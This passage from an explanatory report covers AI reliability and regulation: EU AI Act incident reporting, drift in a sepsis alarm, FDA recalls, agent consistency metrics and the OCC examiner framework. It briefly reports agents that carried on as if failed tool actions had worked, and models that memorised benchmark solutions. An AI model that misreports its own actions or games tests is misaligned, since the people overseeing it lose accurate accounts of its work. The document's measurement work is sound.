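The provider can send an incomplete report first to meet the deadline. Article 73 and the Act's monitoring duties have little to apply to until the high-risk rules begin in December 2027.

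The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how to apply the definition. The Commission appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026. The draft lists "significant drops in accuracy" among its examples of incidents and malfunctions. Its causation test is whether the harm would have happened, or would probably have happened, without the malfunction. Indirect causes count, for example when a system wrongly rates a patient as low risk and a doctor therefore misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find.

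Deployers, such as hospitals, must also report serious incidents they identify. They must tell the provider immediately, which the draft interprets as within 24 hours, and then the authorities. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes on the provider's reporting duties.

After an incident report, the provider must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. Under the draft, software updates, new settings and changes to log files may count as such alterations. A provider that wants to retrain the system quickly should therefore notify the authorities first and keep an exact copy of the faulty version.

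Article 73 has large exceptions. For medical devices, it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and device law covers harm to patients. The draft applies the same limit to financial firms that already report technology incidents under EU financial law. It also counts only large-scale and significant interference with fundamental rights as a breach. A credit model that excluded people from certain neighbourhoods would have to be reported, but one that became less accurate for everyone probably would not. The duty to report physical harm still applies in full to AI in products such as lifts and toys.

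### Why slow drift rarely triggers a report

The sepsis alarm shows how badly Article 73 would fit slow drift if it applied in full. Suppose a patient without an alarm dies of sepsis. Even in perfect condition, the alarm misses one case in five, so the provider has to ask whether this patient was one of the extra misses. If sensitivity has fallen from s₀ to s₁, then

share of missed cases due to the fall = (s₀ − s₁) ÷ (1 − s₁)

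If the share of patients an alarm detects falls from 80% to 60%, the fall accounts for half of the misses (0.2 ÷ 0.4). If it falls only to 75%, the alarm misses 15 more patients a year, but the fall accounts for just 20% of the misses, so any given miss would probably have happened anyway. The chance that the fall caused a particular death is lower still, because earlier treatment might not have saved the patient. A provider could therefore examine each death honestly and never find one that it had to report.

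The calculation changes once someone finds the cause. A working alarm would have caught 60 of the 75 patients on the drug, so if a patient on the drug was missed, there is an 80% chance that the decline was responsible. Incident reporting therefore depends on monitoring to find the pattern first, although the Commission describes the reports as an early warning system.

Device law is better suited to drift because the Medical Device Regulation defines an incident to include "deterioration in the characteristics or performance" of a device, as the European Commission notes. An incident is serious if it led to death or serious harm, or might have. The regulation also requires manufacturers to report significant upward trends in less serious incidents. A provider that measured a fall to 60% would find it hard to argue that it had nothing to report, but neither law helps if nobody counts the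 missed cases.

### Corrective action and withdrawal

Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider with reason to think that its system no longer complies must immediately repair, withdraw, disable or recall it, even if the system has harmed no one. The provider must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. The Act uses "withdrawal" for stopping further supply and "recall" for taking a system back from its users or disabling it. A provider that stopped selling the alarm but left it running in 20 hospitals would have withdrawn it without recalling it.

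This duty works much better than Article 73 for slow drift, because a sensitivity well below the declared 80% is a reason to doubt compliance. But the standard is vague, so the provider could argue that 72% is still an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

Article 26 requires deployers to suspend use of a system and inform the provider and the authority if they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. Read literally, this could require the hospital to suspend the alarm for all patients and lose 15 detections a month, even though the fault affects only patients on the drug. Suspending it only for those patients would be safer, and the hospital could reasonably argue that this meets the purpose of the rule.

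A national authority that finds a breach can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. For medical devices, device-law procedures replace this one if they give equal protection. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* lets the Commission limit some AI Act duties where product law already protects people equally well, so the provider's corrective duties for the alarm may eventually come from device law alone.

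### Recalls and adverse-event reports

Recalls of AI medical devices are uncommon but tend to come early. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) had been recalled. The median time from authorisation to recall was 1.2 years, and a quarter of the recalls came within about eight months. These figures probably understate the typical time to recall, because the FDA had authorised many of the devices recently and any later recalls had yet to happen.

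Of the 43 recalled devices, 13 (30%) had a reported clinical performance study. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* cites an evaluation that found public studies for about half of all AI devices. If half of the 903 devices had one, about 3% of those with a study and about 7% of those without were recalled.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, by Lee and colleagues, examined this link directly by matching every AI device that the FDA had cleared to the agency's recall database in November 2024. They sorted the devices by whether their FDA summaries reported no validation, a test on old data or a prospective trial, and used a survival analysis to account for how long each device had been on sale. According to *PROACTIVE-AI*, they found more recalls per device, and larger ones, among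 devices without reported validation. The other strong predictor of recalls was whether the manufacturer was listed on the stock market, perhaps because listed companies sell to more hospitals, which then find more faults.

*PROACTIVE-AI* describes a program that predicts recalls. The program's most influential input was the number of patients in clinical trials. The paper presents this as independent support for the earlier result, but the program uses the dataset Lee and colleagues compiled, so the agreement adds little support.

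Better testing before release may prevent recalls, or careful companies may both test more and engineer better. Recalls also do not always involve accuracy. Lee and colleagues counted diagnostic errors separately from delays, physical hazards and changes made after release. In the US, a recall can be a software correction that leaves the device in use. A model that slowly gets worse may never be recalled, so the 95% of devices without a recall are not necessarily working well.

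Reports of individual problems have large gaps. The FDA collects them in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers are required to report, while others, such as doctors and patients, can do so voluntarily. In 2024, Handley, Krevat and colleagues reviewed 429 MAUDE reports on AI devices. They judged 108 (25%) to be potentially related to the AI, but 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. Cases that an AI device misses are especially likely to go unreported, because a nurse who gets no alarm has no reason to think that the device failed.

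NIST is now working on guidance. It held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers malfunctions as well as attacks, and describes gaps in how organisations prepare for and respond to incidents. Future work includes collecting evidence, sharing information and clarifying how developers, deployers and users share responsibility. The alarm's supplier and the hospital would have to settle the same issues after nine missed cases.

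NIST's *AI Incident Management* slides describe planned recommendations on misuse and malfunction that concentrate on harm to national security and public safety, so the slow decline of a sepsis alarm may not be a priority. Another project may help sooner with incomplete reports. NIST's *ISO/IEC 25870* describes work on a standard list of what an AI incident report should contain, based partly on a comparison of MAUDE with European and Californian rules. A useful list would include the model's version, its threshold and the date of its last update.

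### Faster repair or weaker review

One argument for approving changes in advance is that waiting can harm patients. The FDA aims to decide most 510(k) applications within 90 days, counting only its own review time. If a new application delayed the repair of the sepsis alarm by three months, the alarm would miss 300 more patients across the 20 hospitals, though nurses might find some of them by hand. A maker that had to file a new application for every update might also update less often, leaving a drifting model in use. The FDA's stated purpose is to support repeated improvement while keeping devices safe and effective.

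*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that the equivalence test in the FDA's 510(k) route lets gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next. A change plan could also let them pass between versions of the same device. If the first version had only a small test on old records, a plan that holds later versions to the same test would repeat its weaknesses, and the FDA would have fewer occasions to ask for better evidence.

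This criticism is mostly about the first authorisation. A good plan can be stricter than ordinary review because the maker commits to pass marks before it knows the results. In the invented plan, the maker could not release a version that missed the pass mark for younger patients, even if its overall sensitivity had improved. Advance approval is therefore reasonable for narrow changes with numerical tests, but it is much harder to defend for a plan that allows "performance improvements" and lets the maker decide later what counts as one.

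The recall studies cannot settle the dispute. Lee and colleagues compared devices by validation and company type, not by whether they had a change plan. Regulators could collect better evidence by asking makers to publish the test results for every update, including failed ones. Hospitals would then know which version they had and how it compared with the one the regulator first reviewed.

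## General-purpose models and AI agents

The sepsis alarm does one job, gives the same score for the same readings, and changes only when someone installs new software. A general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, can write a letter, summarise a patient's record or answer a question about drug doses. A question may have many acceptable answers, and the model may give different ones when asked it again. The model usually runs on the servers of a company, which can replace it. An AI agent is a general-purpose model with access to software tools, so it can also take actions such as searching a database or booking a test.

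Suppose the hospital pays an AI company to use such a model to help with the alarm's 810 alerts a year. At first the model only summarises each flagged patient's record for the nurse. Later, as an agent, it also checks the patient's medicines, orders blood cultures and pages a doctor. The concepts that apply to the alarm also apply to the model, but each needs an addition.

| Concept | Sepsis alarm | General-purpose model |
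|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of summaries that meet doctors' written criteria, which says little about the model's other work |
| Reliability | Sensitivity stays above a minimum | The same record also has to give an acceptable summary every time |
| Drift | Patients or treatments change | The vendor may also change the model |
| Brittleness | An unusual blood analyser | A nurse may also word a request differently |
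| Ground truth | Final diagnosis | Doctors' judgement, with several acceptable answers |

### Accuracy on one task at a time

An overall accuracy figure for a general-purpose model means little, because results vary so much between tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A program then checked whether each agent had made the right changes to the company's records and no others. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of attempts at retail tasks but only 50% of attempts at travel bookings. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69% on retail and 8% on car insurance. The hospital could not tell from these figures how well either model summarises sepsis records.

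Free text is harder to check than a database. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, use a grading method for programming agents that would also suit summaries. Each task has several criteria, and the score is

score = Σ w_i c_i

where c_i is the result on criterion i, from 0 to 1, and the weights w_i add up to 1. If an agent fails a criterion that the task's author marked as essential, the score cannot rise above a cap, such as 0.6. A few tasks also have "gates", and failing one makes the score zero. The hospital could award points for mentioning recent antibiotics and the trend in temperature, cap the score if the admission date is wrong, and give zero to any summary that omits a drug allergy. Otherwise a fluent summary could score 90% without the fact that mattered most.

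### Repeated runs and long chains

A language model writes text one piece at a time, often choosing each piece partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, but even at zero, the same prompt can produce different answers. Tiny rounding differences, which depend partly on how busy the server is, can change a word and then the text after it.

If an agent succeeds on each run with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of k successes in a row is p^k. At 90% per run, the chance of eight in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The same arithmetic applies to the steps within a task. If the hospital's agent takes 20 steps to handle an alert and gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. About 147 of the year's 810 alerts would then involve at least one mistake.

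Independence is a strong assumption, and it is usually wrong for repeated attempts at the same task. Two agents that summarise records could each succeed 90% of the time but fail in different ways. If one has a 10% chance of failing on every attempt, the chance that it summarises a given record correctly eight times in a row is only 43%. If the other always succeeds on nine records in ten and always fails on the remaining one, it would get eight in a row right on 90% of records. The second agent is much easier to manage, because the hospital can find out which records it fails on and give those to a nurse.

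Real agents fall between these extremes. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single runs. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have passed all 20 runs on about 0.03% of tasks. It passed all 20 on 47.5% of tasks because many were consistently easy for it.

The 43% figure also holds for the second agent if the eight patients are different and chosen at random, because each has a 10% chance of being one the agent cannot handle. It does not hold if the failures share a cause, such as a server fault that affects all eight.

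The 82% figure for 20 steps is close to the worst case. If each step fails 1% of the time, the chance of a perfect run is between 80%, when no two failures fall in the same run, and 99%, when the failures at every step fall in the same runs. If an agent noticed and corrected half of its mistakes before they did any harm, the 82% would rise to 90%. But Li and colleagues found that, averaged across models, about 80% of failed runs involved an agent not recovering from a problem with a tool, such as an error message or an unsuccessful search. Some agents carried on as if the action had worked.

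Developers often report a more flattering measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard estimate from N runs with s successes, and the chance that all k attempts succeed has a similar one:

at least one success = 1 − (N−s choose k) ÷ (N choose k)

all successes = (s choose k) ÷ (N choose k)

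If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, two runs picked at random from the ten (k = 2) have a 98% chance of including at least one success and a 62% chance of both being successes. The gap between the two measures can be much wider. Qwen3.8-27B, a small model with downloadable weights, succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 89% of Li and colleagues' tasks, but succeeded every time on only 11%. The first measure is useful to a programmer who can test several attempts and keep the one that works, but a hospital whose agent orders tests needs the second, because a later success does not undo a wrong order.

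### Measuring reliability separately from success

An agent's average success rate does not show whether it fails on a known type of task or unpredictably. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore measured several other properties of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench five times each.

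| Property | How they measured it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Results, actions and costs over repeated runs | Results still varied in all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, tool faults and changed data formats | Most models coped well with faults and formats, but many did worse when the wording changed |
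| Predictability | Agents' stated confidence compared with their results | Calibration improved clearly, but on GAIA agents got little better at telling their successes from their failures |
| Safety | Rule violations and their severity | The newest models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the commonest violation |

The score for consistency of results is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three.

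The models' weakness in handling different wordings is surprising, since they coped with tools that broke. It also matters in a hospital, where one nurse might ask for "signs of infection" and another whether the patient "could be septic". The newest models handled rewording modestly better. GPT-5.5, one of the newest in the study, scores 0.95 and 0.97 for robustness on the two benchmarks, but 0.61 and 0.84 for consistency, according to its *Agent* page on Princeton HAL.

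Agents were also inconsistent in other tests. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), 24 tasks were completed at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them were completed every time. Vrdoljak and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 100 programming tasks. On 80 of these, none of the seven models earned full credit in all five runs. The tasks were chosen because they were difficult for leading models, so agents should be more dependable on routine work.

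### Has reliability kept pace with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability, with moderate progress on the customer service tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Their overall score deliberately excludes accuracy, so an agent that fails every task every time gets full marks for consistent results. It would lose marks if it learned to do half of the tasks most of the time, even though its users would be better off.

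A buyer probably cares more about what share of tasks an agent completes every time, and that share has risen. Claude Opus 5 passed all 20 runs on 47.5% of Li and colleagues' tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in only 32.1% of single runs, so it cannot have passed all 20 runs on more than 32.1% of tasks. The share therefore rose by at least 15 percentage points between the two models. These results cover one company's models on one benchmark, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that reliability has not improved.

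Models still do not reliably repeat their successes. Opus 5's success rate is 19 points lower when it must succeed in all 20 runs of a task rather than in a single run, and the rate for Kimi-K3, a leading Chinese model, falls from 57.4% to 17.6%. Some of that variation may come from the simulated customers, which were also language models and did not always reply in the same way.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that inconsistency would disappear in a model that never fails, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictably they fail. They also argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on its autonomy. An agent that is right 90% of the time could be a good assistant to a nurse who reads every summary. If the hospital let it order tests for 810 patients without anyone checking,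 it would make the wrong order for about 81 of them.

### When the vendor changes the model

Vendors' updates often improve performance, as the jump from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 shows. But on Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3%, compared with 65.4% for the older GPT-5.4, and it was 16 points worse on car insurance. Every model had the same instructions, so GPT-6 Astra might have done better with instructions written for it. An insurer that let its vendor switch models would have had the same drop in performance until somebody rewrote the instructions.

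The best protection is to stay on a fixed version of the model. Many vendors let customers request a specific dated version, which stays the same until the vendor retires it. This gives the hospital time to test the next version, though the vendor still sets the deadline. The hospital also has to keep more than the model fixed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) argues for testing the deployed system. It proposes recording the model's version together with the surrounding software, tools, access rights, hosting and person responsible, and testing again after a material change to any of these. An agent that could only read records last month and can now order drugs needs new tests even if its model is identical.

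### Validating a model that nobody outside can inspect

The hospital can test the vendor's model by giving it work and grading the results, even though it cannot look inside the model. It might take 250 old records of flagged patients, have doctors write the grading criteria, and run the model with the exact instructions and tools that nurses will use. Before grading the model, it should test the grading method. Vrdoljak and colleagues require a known good solution to score 1 and an unchanged program to score 0, and for many tasks they also try deliberate cheats. The hospital could similarly grade a doctor's summary, a blank page and a well-written summary of the wrong patient.

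The records should stay private, because public tests may be in a model's training data. Vrdoljak and colleagues recount that OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, in February 2026. An audit had found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems examined, and there was evidence that leading models had memorised solutions.

Testing many records once measures the success rate more precisely than testing a few repeatedly. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports a correlation of 0.78 between one model's repeated scores on the same task. If the hospital's repeated runs were equally correlated, five runs on each of 50 records would provide as much information as about 61 independent runs (250 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.78)). That would measure an 80% success rate to within 10 points, while one run on each of 250 records would measure it to within 5. The hospital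 needs some repeats to measure consistency, but it could run just a subset of the records five times.

The hospital can use the same records to test an update in a day, without waiting for diagnoses. Suppose the old version produces 200 acceptable summaries and the new one 184. If the hospital compared only the totals, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of the time. Comparing record by record is more sensitive. If the new version fails on 28 records that the old one passed, and passes 12 that the old one failed, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. The doctors can also read the 28 failures to see what went wrong.

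Much of this depends on the vendor's cooperation, which the hospital has to secure in the contract. Useful terms would include:

- a named version, with several months' notice before the vendor retires it
- access to the new version for testing before the switch
- prompt notice of known faults and of changes to the hosting
- records of each run, including the actions the agent took
- a right to leave without penalty if a new version fails the hospital's tests

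A small hospital may not get all of these from a large AI company. If the vendor insists on updating without notice, the hospital can rerun its test records every week, but nurses will sometimes use a bad update for several days before the hospital finds out.

### SR 26-2's exclusion and the OCC's framework

SR 26-2, the American guidance on banks' models, excludes generative AI and AI agents. It covers a bank's statistical credit model, for example, but not an agent that reads loan applications and fills in the bank's forms. When the guidance was issued, the OCC (2026) said the agencies planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of generative AI and agents.

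*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, supports the exclusion but not the gap it left. It argues that rigidly applying the old framework to language models had slowed careful use, but that examiners would still ask banks how they test and challenge such systems. Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, and his colleagues think the exclusion made it harder for regulators to compare banks' agents.

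The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with its framework for bank examiners. According to a footnote, SR 26-2's principles cover AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so the new framework is more applicable to models that are generative or agentic. It has sixteen components in six pillars, and some components belong to more than one.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Examples of components |
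|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is unfit | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unsafe actions | Human controls, data governance, privacy |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | Governance, performance monitoring |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and recovers | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
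| Assurance | Whether the controls keep working | Testing, vendor risk, internal audit |

The framework also offers an illustrative way to sort uses into tiers. Under the OCC's overarching principle, a bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" to the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The EU's tiers, by contrast, depend mainly on the type of product or use. The OCC's approach would move the hospital's agent to a higher tier once it began to order tests, even though its model had not changed.

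Morrison Foerster reports that a bank may set its performance measures and alert levels according to a use's consequences, autonomy, expected variability and rate of change. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Tracking rare events matters because average accuracy doesn't show how much harm each error does. An agent that issues 10,000 refunds a month and gets ten wrong is 99.9% accurate, whether each mistake costs $50 or one of them costs $100,000. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes it as common for most of an agent's failures to be harmless and a few to be catastrophic, and recommends checking the agent's whole sequence of actions as well as its final result.

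The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may all depend on how material the use is. The OCC also suggests adapting principles from model risk management to systems whose outputs vary between runs or that a vendor continuously updates. These passages address the right problems, but they don't specify how many runs to test, how consistent the results must be or what to retest after an update.

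They are also not binding. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Because the OCC does not treat AI as a separate risk category, an AI agent that sends refunds to the wrong customers is an operational risk, and one that breaks a consumer law is a compliance risk. Banks still have to decide for themselves how much testing is enough.

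### Do existing frameworks stretch this far?

Existing risk management frameworks arguably still work for general-purpose models if each assessment is limited to a specific use. Nobody can establish whether such a model is accurate in general, but a hospital can test whether a fixed version, with fixed instructions, writes acceptable summaries of flagged patients' records. Because that test covers one system, one task and one population, the usual steps apply, from setting a pass mark to monitoring after release. Repeated runs and reworded requests are extra tests within the same process. Keeping AI inside the existing risk categories also has a practical advantage, because the people who already manage payments or patient safety remain responsible when an agent does the work.

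Hsu and colleagues argue that this is not enough for agents, because no published standard sets out how to make a claim that others can test about what an agent may do, how autonomously, in what setting and within what limits. They propose a "profile" for each agent that contains such a claim and lists the changes that would void it. A bank could first base the claim on its own documents, then test it where the agent runs, and finally have an independent assessor repeat the tests. The claim would fail if, for example, the bank said that a person approves every action but its logs showed staff clicking "approve" without reading. The proposal is a working draft, so nobody yet knows whether it would reduce failures.

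Scale is a more serious problem. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building agents on a shared platform. Some platforms select an agent's tools anew for each session, and staff create and change agents continuously. A validation that takes two months would be out of date before it finished. A fault in a shared tool could also affect every agent at once, even if each had passed its own tests.

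Existing frameworks therefore apply well to a general-purpose model with a fixed job, but poorly to one that staff can use for anything. For the second kind, Hsu and colleagues suggest using software to make forbidden actions impossible, and testing those limits instead of each agent's work. Testers can check the limits, though doing so doesn't measure how well the agents do their work. The hospital cannot test every question a nurse might ask the model, but it can test whether any request, however worded, gets the agent to order a drug without a doctor's approval.
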